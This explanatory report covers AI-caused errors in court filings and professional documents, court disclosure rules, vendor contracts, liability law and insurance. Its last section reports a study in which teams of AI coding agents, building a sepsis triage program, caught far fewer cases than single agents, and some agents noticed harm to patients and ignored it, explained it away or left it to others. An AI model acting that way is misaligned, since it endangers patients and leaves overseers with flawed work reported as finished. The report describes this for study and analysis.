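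That rule, which the district adopted in *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024), took effect on 3 September 2024. A party that uses generative AI to prepare a brief must disclose this on the first page, and the judge can order the party to identify the parts prepared with AI. A party whose brief carries no such notice "certifies that no part of the brief was prepared using generative artificial intelligence". Unlike Starr's certificate, which promised a check without revealing whether anyone had used AI, the new rule reveals AI use but does not require the party to say whether anyone checked the result. Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024) describes a decision that the rule does not cover complaints, which set out a plaintiff's claims, so a man without a lawyer could not have broken it in his.

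The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a certificate much like Starr's. King & Spalding's *U.S. Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024) quotes the November 2023 proposal, which would have required filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI in drafting or that a person had reviewed all the text it generated. According to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024), more than a dozen lawyers objected that the rule was unnecessary or ambiguous, or that it would discourage useful work with AI, and a federal judge in Texas also opposed it.

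On 10 June 2024 the Fifth Circuit announced that it would not adopt the proposed AI rule "at this time". It explained that existing rules already required filers to check their documents and that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse" (Bloomberg Law, *Fifth Circuit Won't Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback*, 2024). The Northern District of Texas, whose decisions the Fifth Circuit reviews, signed its own disclosure rule into effect the same day.

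In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit later sanctioned a lawyer for AI errors under its existing powers, without needing a special rule. The judges did not believe the account she first gave them, and a person willing to give such an account might also have signed a false routine certificate.

### New York's policy against disclosure

New York's state courts have taken the clearest position against mandatory disclosure. The advisory committee rejected a ban on AI use because AI is now built into so many programs that people can use it unknowingly, and because a ban would rule out valuable uses. It also wanted to keep different judges from setting different rules, as has happened in the federal courts.

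The committee argued against disclosure on the grounds that a court has no reason to ask whether AI helped draft a document if a lawyer has carefully reviewed it. That is true, but disclosure would be most useful when nobody has reviewed the document, because the opponent or judge is then the next person who could catch the error. A stronger argument against disclosure is that a lawyer who skips the review may also skip the disclosure.

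The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) adopted a policy that judges should neither prohibit AI in preparing court papers nor require people to disclose it when they file. The policy is Part 161 of the court rules and has been in force since 1 June 2026. Judges who still want a rule are encouraged to use a model rule, which includes a warning that AI can invent cases and requires anyone who uses AI to "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that nothing in it is fabricated. Signing the paper counts as certifying that this review took place, so there is no extra form.

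The model rule is mostly a reminder, as the committee acknowledged. It also leaves a gap when several people work on a document, because the person who used AI has the duty to review but whoever signs provides the certificate. A signer who does not know that a colleague used AI could certify a review without realising that the rule required one, though New York's general rules on false statements would still apply.

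Part 161 does not expressly cancel the rules of individual judges, several of whom required disclosure when the committee did its survey. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* reports that a bill in the state legislature would require disclosure. The state policy does not bind federal judges in New York. Yeary (2026) reports that Judge Broderick, who sits in the federal court in Manhattan, requires parties to disclose any generative AI they use to prepare a filing. A lawyer may therefore have to disclose AI use in Judge Broderick's courtroom but not in a nearby state court.

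### Evidence is treated differently

New York's policy does not apply to evidence. The committee's evidence group thought lawyers should disclose any evidence that AI generated or enhanced, and any use of AI by their expert witnesses. Similarly, an order in Cabarrus County, North Carolina, has since December 2025 required disclosure when AI creates, alters or analyses evidence, but not when it helps with drafting or research, according to RAILS (2026), a group that follows AI rules in the courts. Denning notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* that the order includes a chart showing what to disclose in common situations.

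In November 2024, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, Australia, issued a practice note that barred generative AI from producing the content of affidavits and witness statements but allowed it for written arguments if the author verified the citations. This distinction makes sense because readers cannot check the evidence in an affidavit or statement in a database as they could a citation, as the English victim's statement written with Copilot showed.

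The New York evidence group also provided a good example of disclosure. In a footnote to its report, the group states that Microsoft's Copilot wrote the conclusion, quotes the one-line request, and says that it reviewed the text and added it unedited. Readers can tell which passage came from a model and what people did with it afterwards, which is more than most court orders require.

### Other rules in force

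Marbut (2026) reports in *Courts have their eyes on artificial intelligence* that the state trial courts in Florida's Broward and Miami-Dade counties issued orders in January 2026 that require disclosure of AI use and provide for penalties. The federal court in Tyler, Texas, part of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, has responded to a growing number of AI-assisted filings with a *Standing Order on Disclosure and Certification Requirements*. The district's local rules only remind filers to check their work.

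The Illinois Supreme Court, by contrast, authorises AI use that meets legal and ethical standards, and its policy is that courts should not require disclosure in pleadings. Even so, the New York survey contains three entries for the mortgage foreclosure section of Chicago's county court, two that require a statement about AI and one under which filers need not make one. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) reports that the Texas Supreme Court planned to discuss a complete ban.

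Canadian courts were early to require disclosure. Manitoba's Court of King's Bench directed filers in June 2023 to indicate how they used AI, and Yukon's Supreme Court requires them to name the tool and its purpose. Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration in the document's first paragraph, and the parties must inform each other as well as the court. New Zealand's guidelines expect lawyers to disclose AI use only if a court asks. The New York survey recorded these rules in 2025.

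In England, the High Court dealt with the false citations in *Ayinde* under lawyers' existing duties. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, has since consulted on rules for AI in court documents, and the consultation closed in April 2026.

### When the signer does not know

The filer makes all these statements to the court. In the cases described earlier, the knowledge that a model had written something was often lost before filing, when one colleague sent a draft to another.

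A disclosure rule might have helped in *Lacey*, where the partner who had used AI belonged to the firm that filed the brief. A required heading on the first page could have reminded him to tell K&L Gates or to check the citations himself. A rule might also have helped in *Lexos*, where the drafter was one of the signers.

A disclosure rule would have helped much less in the Utah case, where only an unlicensed clerk knew that ChatGPT had been used. If the lawyers had filed the same petition as a brief in the Northern District of Texas, they would have left out the AI notice and so certified, falsely but in good faith, that nobody had used AI. The rule has no exception for a filer who did not know, although a judge could take that into account when choosing a penalty. In *Reddy*, the Calgary lawyer may even have asked his contractor about AI use and been told a lie.

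False statements of this kind limit what a judge can infer from a brief with no AI notice. Suppose people use AI on 40 of every 100 briefs and the filers disclose it on half of those. Of the 80 briefs without a notice, 20, or one in four, still involved AI. If the judge is reassured by the missing notice and reads those 80 less carefully, the rule could make errors harder to catch.

A court rule can still prompt colleagues to discuss AI use, because a signer who has to make a statement about it has a reason to ask them. The Denton County District Courts in Texas strengthen that reason by requiring lawyers to acknowledge that the court can sanction them for failures by their staff or co-counsel as well as their own. But people sometimes conceal AI use to avoid losing trust, and a higher penalty for the signer does not make a contractor's answer more truthful.

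Rule 11 makes every signer responsible without specifying who should check the submission. The California order in the table gives that job to the lead trial lawyer. It also requires lawyers to keep their prompts, which would help a court trace the source of an error later. However, the certificate is required only if the submission contains AI-generated text, so the lead lawyer must first find out whether it does.

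The federal court for western North Carolina avoids this problem in one part of its certificate. Filers must certify that they used no AI for research except the AI built into standard legal databases. They must also certify that a lawyer on the case, or a paralegal working under one, has checked every statement and citation. This second promise applies no matter who or what wrote the brief, so a lawyer who is wrong about whether AI was used will still catch an invented case if the check is done.

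### Whether the orders are worth the trouble

Supporters argue that the orders warn people who do not know that AI invents cases, and that having to sign a certification prompts them to check. The warning was probably more valuable in 2023 than it is now, at least for lawyers. Many lawyers sanctioned since then had received training or warnings from their firms.

People without lawyers, who account for most of the known cases, may still need the warning. The New York committee noted that they have fewer chances to learn about AI and may not know the ordinary rules. They may never see a standing order on a judge's web page, but they are more likely to see a certificate they have to file at the start of the case. The committee was also considering adding AI guidance to the written information that courts give them.

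Supporters also say that disclosure alerts the judge and the opponent, who can then check an AI-assisted brief more closely. Gabriel Fuentes, a federal judge in Chicago, required disclosure to help the court confirm the accuracy of legal research, but assured lawyers that the requirement was not meant "to trigger greater judicial scrutiny". These positions seem hard to reconcile. Disclosure gives little protection unless it changes how the judge reads the brief, but the prospect of extra scrutiny gives lawyers a reason not to disclose. Fuentes later withdrew the order as slightly burdensome and no longer necessary, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

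Critics say that the orders duplicate Rule 11, which already makes the signer responsible for every citation. This is largely true of orders that only remind signers of that duty. Certification orders can add something if they specify what Rule 11 leaves open, such as who must check the citations, and disclosure orders require information that Rule 11 does not.

The objection about definitions is harder to answer. One judge in Atlanta requires disclosure of AI used "in any capacity", which, read literally, covers a spelling checker. The New South Wales practice note avoids this by excluding tools that only correct spelling or grammar, transcribe speech or help with formatting. Exceptions can also be too wide. The ban in Ohio and the certificate in North Carolina both exempt the established legal databases, which now contain generative AI. The New York committee cites a 2024 Stanford test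 in which Westlaw's AI research tool gave false information in 33% of its answers and Lexis's in 17%. Later versions may be better, but a lawyer could file a case invented by such a tool and still comply with the part of the order that concerns AI.

Critics also say the orders discourage legitimate use of AI and catch careful lawyers in technical mistakes. In Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, Maura Grossman, who co-wrote a 2023 critique that the New York committee cites, predicts that lawyers told to save every prompt will decide not to use AI. Her co-author Paul Grimm, a retired judge, warns that lawyers who practise in several courts are more likely to make mistakes when each judge has a different order. Such a lawyer could break a disclosure rule even if the brief has no errors.

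### Evidence on compliance and error rates

Both sides argue mainly from existing duties, practical burdens and individual cases. Neither offers data on how many filers comply, or on whether false citations become less common after a court adopts an order. Fuentes withdrew his order after trying it, which is useful evidence, but it reflects only one judge's impression.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Skitka, who found that telling students to verify an aid's output did not significantly reduce their errors. This is a reason to doubt that reminders do much. A signed certificate might work better, since people in other experiments checked more when they expected to be held accountable for how they checked. But a lawyer who signs the same form with every brief may stop paying attention to it.

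Courts could test whether requiring a certificate reduces the share of briefs that cite invented cases. Many federal districts assign cases to judges largely at random, and judges in the same district often have different orders. Researchers could run every brief through a citation lookup tool and compare the share containing invented cases under judges who require a certificate and judges who don't. If one brief in 1,000 contained an invented case and a certificate halved that rate, a study would need about 47,000 briefs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate without a certificate were one in 100, about 4,700 in each group would be enough.

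Even if one brief in 100 contained an AI error, a single judge would see too few errors to tell whether an order was working. A study of the orders' effect would also have to include briefs whose filers disclosed nothing, since looking only at disclosed AI use would miss people who signed a brief without knowing that AI had been used.

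## How contracts and liability law divide the cost of an error

A judge can make everyone who signed a false brief explain it and pay for it. Most professional documents don't carry a signature that certifies their contents in this way. When a consultant's report or a newspaper supplement cites sources that don't exist, the contracts first determine who bears the cost. Negligence and product liability law sometimes shift that cost, and sometimes a company accepts it to protect its reputation.

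### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, to review the IT system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, then alerted the media to false material in it. Fortune (2025) reports that this included references to papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

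The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released its correspondence with Deloitte under freedom of information law. On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of errors. One legal scholar had confirmed that two works cited under her name did not exist, and the report relied on one of them on five pages.

The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte staff had also used it to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte set this out in a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, and accepted that it had probably contributed to the errors. Its staff had apologised to the employment department straight away, but had described the problem as poorly transcribed references. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, complained that "at no point" had anyone told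 her department that AI was the cause.

Rishniw asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11 because that payment had depended on a report of professional quality. Deloitte had also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. It repaid the instalment, about 22% of the contract's original value, and kept the rest of the fee. Its chief risk officer directed a review of both documents it had delivered, and Deloitte corrected them and stood by every finding. In its covering letter, Deloitte said the report's methodology now recorded the agreed use of AI on computer code, but it mentioned no similar note about the citations, where AI had caused the errors.

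Anyone at Deloitte who wrote or reviewed the report could have looked up the references, and so could the department before publishing it. Searching for a book title takes a minute, though the department had a fair excuse for not checking, since it was paying for an independent expert so that it could rely on one. The people whose benefits the system can cut had the most at stake, but they had no contract with Deloitte and no claim to any of the refund.

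The amount repaid is a poor measure of the harm. The department got this sum because a payment of that size was tied to the final report. Without that instalment, it would probably have had to show what the false references had cost it, which is difficult when the customer accepts that the findings still stand. According to a footer on Deloitte's letters, a scheme under Australian professional standards law limits the firm's liability, though such schemes set limits well above a refund of this size.

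### A reading list of invented books

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* distributed "Heat Index", a summer supplement. Its reading list recommended *Nightshade Market*, crediting it to the novelist Min Jin Lee, who did not write it. The freelance writer who compiled the list had used AI without checking the result, and said that more than half of the books were fake, according to Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*. The writer worked for King Features, which is owned by the publisher Hearst and sells comics, columns and ready-made supplements to newspapers.

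King Features had a strict policy against using AI to create material, but it wasn't clear who there was responsible for editing the supplement. The *Sun-Times* didn't edit it. A spokesman for the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, says in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that nobody there reviewed inserts from King Features. Chicago Public Media had wrongly assumed that King Features would edit them, because its parent company publishes newspapers. Melissa Bell, Chicago Public Media's chief executive, had renewed the arrangement soon after taking over. Telander quotes her in *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism* as writing that she "didn't deeply investigate the editions". The *Inquirer*'s publisher said that its newsroom wasn't involved in the supplement.

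Readers could not have known any of this. The list had no byline, and Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) notes that the cover carried the *Sun-Times* name without marking the contents as licensed. The newspaper's name therefore worked somewhat like a signature endorsing the contents, but no rule required anyone at the newspaper to have read them.

The freelance writer took all the blame and lost the work. "They trust that the content they purchase is accurate and I betrayed that trust," he told NPR, as quoted in WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*. The *Sun-Times* promised not to charge subscribers for the edition, according to a statement in Miller's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025). Bell published an apology of more than 2,400 words that listed five human mistakes, including her own quick approval. King Features blamed the freelancer's undisclosed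 use of AI in a statement, and its chief executive declined to comment to the trade publication Ragan. Neither Bauder nor Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* mentions any payment from King Features to the newspapers.

Checking this list would have been even easier than checking Deloitte's references, and a book blogger seems to have been the first to do it. The *Sun-Times* has since promised to label licensed material and have its editors review it. The review could catch an invented book, while the label would only help readers know whom to blame.

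### What the AI vendor's contract leaves to the customer

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the companies whose models generated the nonexistent books and papers paid anything, and their contracts are one reason to expect that they didn't. Such contracts usually include a disclaimer, which denies any promise that the product is accurate, and a cap on what the vendor will pay if it is liable anyway. They may also include an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses if a third party sues.

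LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2026), in force since 5 June, cover one of the two main legal research services in the United States. Thomson Reuters' *General Terms and Conditions* (2023) are the American terms of the other, whose products include Westlaw and CoCounsel:

| | LexisNexis | Thomson Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks AI output | Users "are responsible for verifying any information" | The customer is "solely responsible" for its accuracy and review |
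| Promise about quality | None; the service comes "as is" | The service will broadly match its documentation; the only remedy is repair or replacement |
| Most the vendor will pay | The customer's direct losses or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is less | In any calendar year, the previous 12 months' fees for that service, with exceptions such as fraud |
| Losses it will not cover | Indirect losses, including lawyers' fees | Indirect losses, lost profits, and penalties from a governmental or regulatory authority |

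Suppose a small firm pays $3,000 a year for such a tool, files a brief citing a case the tool invented, and has to pay $20,000 towards its opponent's legal fees. Under the LexisNexis terms, the vendor is not liable for errors in its service. Even if a court refused to enforce that clause, the cap would limit the firm's claim to $3,000, or 15% of its loss, and the vendor could argue that the loss is indirect and therefore excluded.

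LexisNexis indemnifies customers only against claims that the service infringes someone else's intellectual property, and only if the customer has followed the agreement and not combined the service with unapproved products. The indemnity does not cover a client's lawsuit over bad advice. Large firms can often negotiate better terms, so these documents show a vendor's opening terms and what a small customer probably has to accept.

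Some of the LexisNexis terms also make the required check harder. A firm needs written permission before it can have an AI agent from another company log in and search for the cited judgments. External professional service providers may not use the firm's accounts either, which could affect contract brief writers like the one in *Mavy*, whose work most needs checking at the source. LexisNexis has ordinary commercial reasons for both restrictions, and firms can still use LexisNexis's own agents and the free court databases.

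Thomson Reuters' *AI Usage Policy* (2026) goes further by regulating how customers work. Customers may not use AI output to help give legal advice unless a qualified professional has reviewed it first. They also may not remove marks that show where the output came from, or present it as entirely human work. If lawyers followed these last two rules, colleagues who receive their drafts would more often know that AI had been used. But the customer owes these duties to Thomson Reuters, which is unlikely to see an email that breaches them. The colleague who receives the draft is not a party to the contract.

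### The companies behind the vendor

A legal AI tool often runs on another company's model, and it can also include another company's tool, so one wrong answer can pass through several companies, each with its own terms. Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026) requires customers to also follow the usage rules of any outside model suppliers. Luminance's *AI and Legal Disclaimer* states that the output of its contract-review software needs review, and adds further terms for those who use LexisNexis's Protégé assistant through the software.

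Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, call such a network an AI supply chain. They sort its members into six roles: computing infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries that adapt or monitor what these companies supply, companies that offer the product to users, and the users themselves. They list "dispersed responsibility" among the ways these chains cause harm. Faults are hard to trace because one system's output may become another's input or training data, with little documentation of who depends on whom.

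The four words in their title name the possible responses to a harm. Recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. In the two cases above, the newspapers withdrew the supplement from their digital editions, Deloitte corrected its report and refunded part of its fee, and the *Sun-Times* changed its procedures. These were all well-known companies near the end of the chain. The model suppliers could have done the most to prevent similar errors at other firms, but they had no reported part in the response.

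### Who answers for a coding agent's work

Software developers have handed more of their work to AI agents than most professions have. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents for nine coding tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Two researchers independently read the documents for clauses on ownership, liability, data and delegated use, then settled their disagreements. They found the same basic arrangement throughout, in which users get rights in the tool's output and are responsible for whether it is correct and lawful.

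The vendors differ more on who pays when something goes wrong. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its liability at $100 or what the customer has paid, whichever is greater. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require users to indemnify them against various claims. OpenAI indemnifies business customers for some claims about output, but not if the customer ignored or switched off relevant citation, filtering or safety features. That condition at least gives customers a reason to use those features.

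Few of the clauses distinguish between a suggestion that a developer reads and accepts and a change that an agent makes alone. Anthropic's terms do mention "Actions", such as manipulating software, but the user bears the risk of those too. Treude argues that this division of responsibility made sense when the tool was an elaborate autocomplete, but fits less well as agents plan and carry out long series of changes. The paper suggests tracking separately who started an action, who approved the plan, who executed it and who released the result. Whether an approver can really be responsible for such work depends on how much of it a person can check.

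The sample consists of public terms as they stood on 12 February 2026, so it can't show what large customers negotiate. The only document for Amazon's tool was a 2023 service-level agreement, a type of contract that mainly covers whether a service is running. Courts also may not enforce every clause. Still, competing vendors divide responsibility in much the same way, so a developer who dislikes one vendor's terms will find similar ones at the next. Many developers may not know about this division, since the terms appear when they open an account and rarely in the tool itself.

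### Why checking the work does not transfer responsibility for it

In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) theorise that verification cost and responsibility transferability determine which tasks organisations will hand to outside AI services. Verification cost is what it takes to establish that an output is correct, complete and defensible. Responsibility transferability is how far a contract, professional rules or working practice can transfer the duty to answer for the output to someone else.

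They expect organisations to buy a task as a component when its output is cheap to check and responsibility for it can be transferred, as with extracting data from standard forms. If checking is expensive or responsibility can't be transferred, they expect the organisation to keep control over the evidence, the review and the sign-off, which they call the accountability boundary. An AI agent may still do some of the work inside that boundary. Many services combine the two approaches. A law firm, for example, might buy citation checking but keep the final opinion in-house.

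A buyer can verify an output perfectly and still be unable to pass on responsibility for it. Hydari and Muzaffar give the example of a lawyer, who remains responsible for a filed brief even if every citation in it has been verified, because no contract can remove the lawyer's professional duty.

The reading list shows the same thing outside a regulated profession. The *Sun-Times* could have verified the titles for almost nothing. It could also have made King Features promise in writing that the supplement was accurate. The newspaper might then have recovered money, but its readers would still have blamed it. This suggests a weakness in the theory, which groups contractual, professional and practical transfers together. Financial liability is much easier to transfer than responsibility in the eyes of a client or reader, and an organisation that has transferred the first may believe it has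 transferred both.

Deloitte's client bought a review because it could not easily judge for itself whether a complicated IT system was working properly. It was partly paying for someone else to take responsibility for the answer. When references in the review turned out to be wrong, the client got back about a fifth of the price.

Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their theory with examples from law, audit, medicine and procurement, but have not tested it on data. One testable prediction is that firms will outsource tasks they now keep in-house as certification, warranties and insurance develop and make responsibility easier to transfer.

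### Law that a contract cannot remove

A contract binds its parties, but a passenger, patient or newspaper reader who never agreed to the AI vendor's terms can still sue under general law. Some laws also apply whatever the parties have agreed.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. A passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares, and it answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

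The tribunal rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false statement made carelessly, and reasonable reliance that causes a loss. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision shows that ordinary negligence law can cover purely financial losses of this kind.

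The passenger in *Moffatt* did not have to check the chatbot's answer against the other page, since a customer has no reason to trust one part of a company's website more than another. A lawyer using a research tool is in a much weaker position because lawyers have professional training, a duty to check, and a contract that requires it. *Moffatt* also does less to weaken disclaimers than people often suppose. The airline mentioned its contract terms but did not give the tribunal the relevant part, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a well-written exclusion would have worked. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the company that supplied the chatbot was not a party.

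California has put a similar rule into statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot defend themselves by saying that the AI caused it autonomously. The law thus prevents the kind of responsibility gap in which everyone blames the AI. Defendants may still dispute causation or foreseeability and argue that somebody else was at fault, so a vendor can blame the user for not checking and the user can blame the vendor for the error. The statute creates no new right to sue and does not cancel liability caps. Whether a plaintiff can recover a purely financial loss still depends on the underlying claim, and California negligence law often doesn't allow it.

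The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is much stricter on vendors, but covers a narrower set of harms. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causation in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to exclude or limit this liability to the injured person.

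Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company until the national law is in place.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive allows only individuals to claim, for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes pure financial loss, as well as property and data used only for professional purposes. A patient hurt because medical software calculated the wrong dose may therefore have a claim, but a company that cancels a contract because of a false AI summary does not, and neither does a law firm that has to pay a sanction. The European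 Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

Contract and negligence law therefore govern most of the errors described so far. National law can still limit the effect of a vendor's contract. In England, for example, a business can exclude liability for financial loss caused by its negligence only if the exclusion is reasonable, and a court may consider which party could more easily have insured against the loss.

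### Insurance and the AI exclusion

Professionals usually rely on insurance to cover losses that a contract leaves with them. Many professional liability policies cover mistakes in the work regardless of which tools the professional used, though they often exclude fines and sanctions. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly.

Verisk, which writes standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general business liability policies from January 2026. These have limited effect on drafting errors, because general liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, and usually leave professional mistakes to a separate policy. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and for those that cover company directors. It applies to claims arising from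 anyone's use of AI, specifically including claims over a failure to detect that a third party made something with AI and claims over promises made by a chatbot.

Under wording like that, the newspapers would have had no insurance cover for a claim over the reading list, even though none of their staff had used AI. Air Canada would also have had no cover for a claim over its chatbot. A firm could follow all its own AI policies and still lose its cover because a contractor lied.

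An exclusion of this kind also makes an error's origin matter far more than it did in *State v. Smith*. The insurer has to decide whether AI was involved, because an invented case is covered if an associate misremembered it but not if a model generated it. A firm that keeps good records of its AI use may be giving the insurer evidence for refusing a claim. Alabama's bar recommends such records because they help people find and correct errors, so an insurer that wanted fewer errors would do better to require them than to penalise firms for keeping them.

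It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions, and other insurers see a market. In 2025 Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly. The policy pays if a tool performs worse than Armilla expected at the start, so a tool that keeps inventing cases at its usual rate might never trigger a payout. Even so, this kind of cover requires someone to measure the tool's error rate before the policy is sold, and that measurement could be worth more to customers than the payout.

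### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

A common view, which comes from legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), is that the loss from an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and society spends the least on accidents and precautions together.

The user is a strong candidate to bear the cost of an invented citation. The lawyer knows whether the text is for a court filing or a private note, and can look up a case in minutes. The vendor sees neither the final document nor what depends on it. A tool that costs a few thousand dollars a year may contribute to a £90 million dispute like *Al-Haroun*, and a vendor liable for all the resulting losses would have to charge every customer for the risk taken by a few. Customers who expected the vendor to pay would also have less reason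 to check.

The vendor can fix a fault once for all its customers. Suppose 2,000 firms each produce 500 AI-assisted documents a year, and looking up the citations in one document costs $10 of staff time. Together the firms spend $10 million a year. If the vendor could spend $1 million a year to have its software look up every citation before displaying it, the checking would cost a tenth as much. The vendor also knows the tool's error rate better than any customer and can test a new model before release. But it has little legal reason to spend that money under the contracts above, because they cap its liability at one year's fees, which is a small part of a serious loss.

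However, this calculation overstates the saving, because a person still has to read each judgment and doing so confirms that the case exists. The vendor's lookup therefore saves careful firms almost nothing. It mainly helps careless firms, and the opponents and judges who would otherwise have to find those firms' mistakes.

The vendor and the user can therefore each prevent some errors more easily than the other can, which is an argument for making each liable for those errors. A vendor could reasonably be liable for citations to cases that its own database shows do not exist, and for failing to meet any accuracy it has advertised. The user could be liable when a real case does not say what the document claims. Courts can divide a loss between two careless parties in this way, but the standard terms prevent much of that division between a vendor and its customer because they assign nearly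 all of the loss to the customer in advance.

Competition may instead put some pressure on vendors to reduce errors, because firms can stop using a tool that embarrasses them. That pressure is weaker when customers can't compare error rates and when most vendors offer similar terms. Better tools may also lead users to check less, as the students in the circuit-board experiment did when they worked after a reliable robot.

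The argument for making the user bear the whole loss is weakest when the work takes a long time to check. A lawyer can verify a brief with 20 citations in an afternoon, but a developer whose agent changes thousands of lines of code overnight may need longer to review the changes than it would have taken to write them. People outside the contract have the strongest claim to recover their losses from someone else. The welfare recipients affected by Deloitte's review could not have checked it before the department relied on it, had not chosen the tool, and never agreed to a liability cap.

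## How errors spread and are traced in chains of AI agents

AI vendors' contracts leave the customer to check a model's output. But in an agent pipeline, where AI agents pass work to one another, that output usually goes to another model next.

### From one agent's mistake to the next agent's premise

Suppose a law firm uses four agents to answer a motion: one researches the law, one drafts the response, one checks it and one files it. The research agent finds a real judgment that rejected a late claim, but writes in its notes that the court allowed the claim. The drafting agent is told to write from the notes, so it builds an argument on the judgment. The checking agent receives the draft and the notes and confirms that they match. The filing agent confirms the page count and the checking agent's approval, then submits the document.

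Only the research agent misread anything. The other three followed their instructions, yet each handoff made the false statement look better supported. It first appeared in a summary, then became the basis of an argument, and reached the filing agent as approved text. A checking agent could have caught the error by reading the judgment, but comparing the draft with the notes can reveal only mistakes introduced later.

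An error can also start at the handoff. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which agents had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair went into the final answer. Checking only the program's output would not have revealed the error.

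### Single agents compared with teams

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. The study used five Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Each team had nine copies of one model. One, the project manager, split the task into eight modules and gave one to each of the eight coders, who could not message one another. The agents shared files but not their reasoning, so a coder saw a colleague's work but not any doubts the colleague had about it.

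In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. The agents had to choose between these goals because the test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients. Meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them, and even a program that treated nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient.

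Teams of agents sacrificed more patients than single agents did. The share of cases caught was lower for teams by about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Each figure comes from roughly 30 runs per arrangement.

The stronger models did worst on this task, but not on a second one, where the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views without promoting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on the second task, about 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing the model alone, or by testing the team on a different task.

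To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent in a run had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix that harm. Mythos Preview teams tested less often than single agents, found harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found. Some agents saw the problem and ignored it, explained it away, or left it to someone else.

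A regression then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours explain. Across the five models, single agents' catch rate was 24.1 points higher than that of teams. Controlling for testing reduced the difference to 18.4 points, adding discovery reduced it to 16.8, and adding attempted fixes reduced it to 3.9. Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap, and the remainder is not statistically significant.

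That percentage probably overstates how well diffusion explains the result. Testing and discovery account for only about 30% of the gap, and most of the rest comes from attempted fixes. A successful fix by definition makes the program catch more patients, so attempted fixes are close to the outcome they are supposed to explain. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's final score, though it had to quote evidence for every label. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

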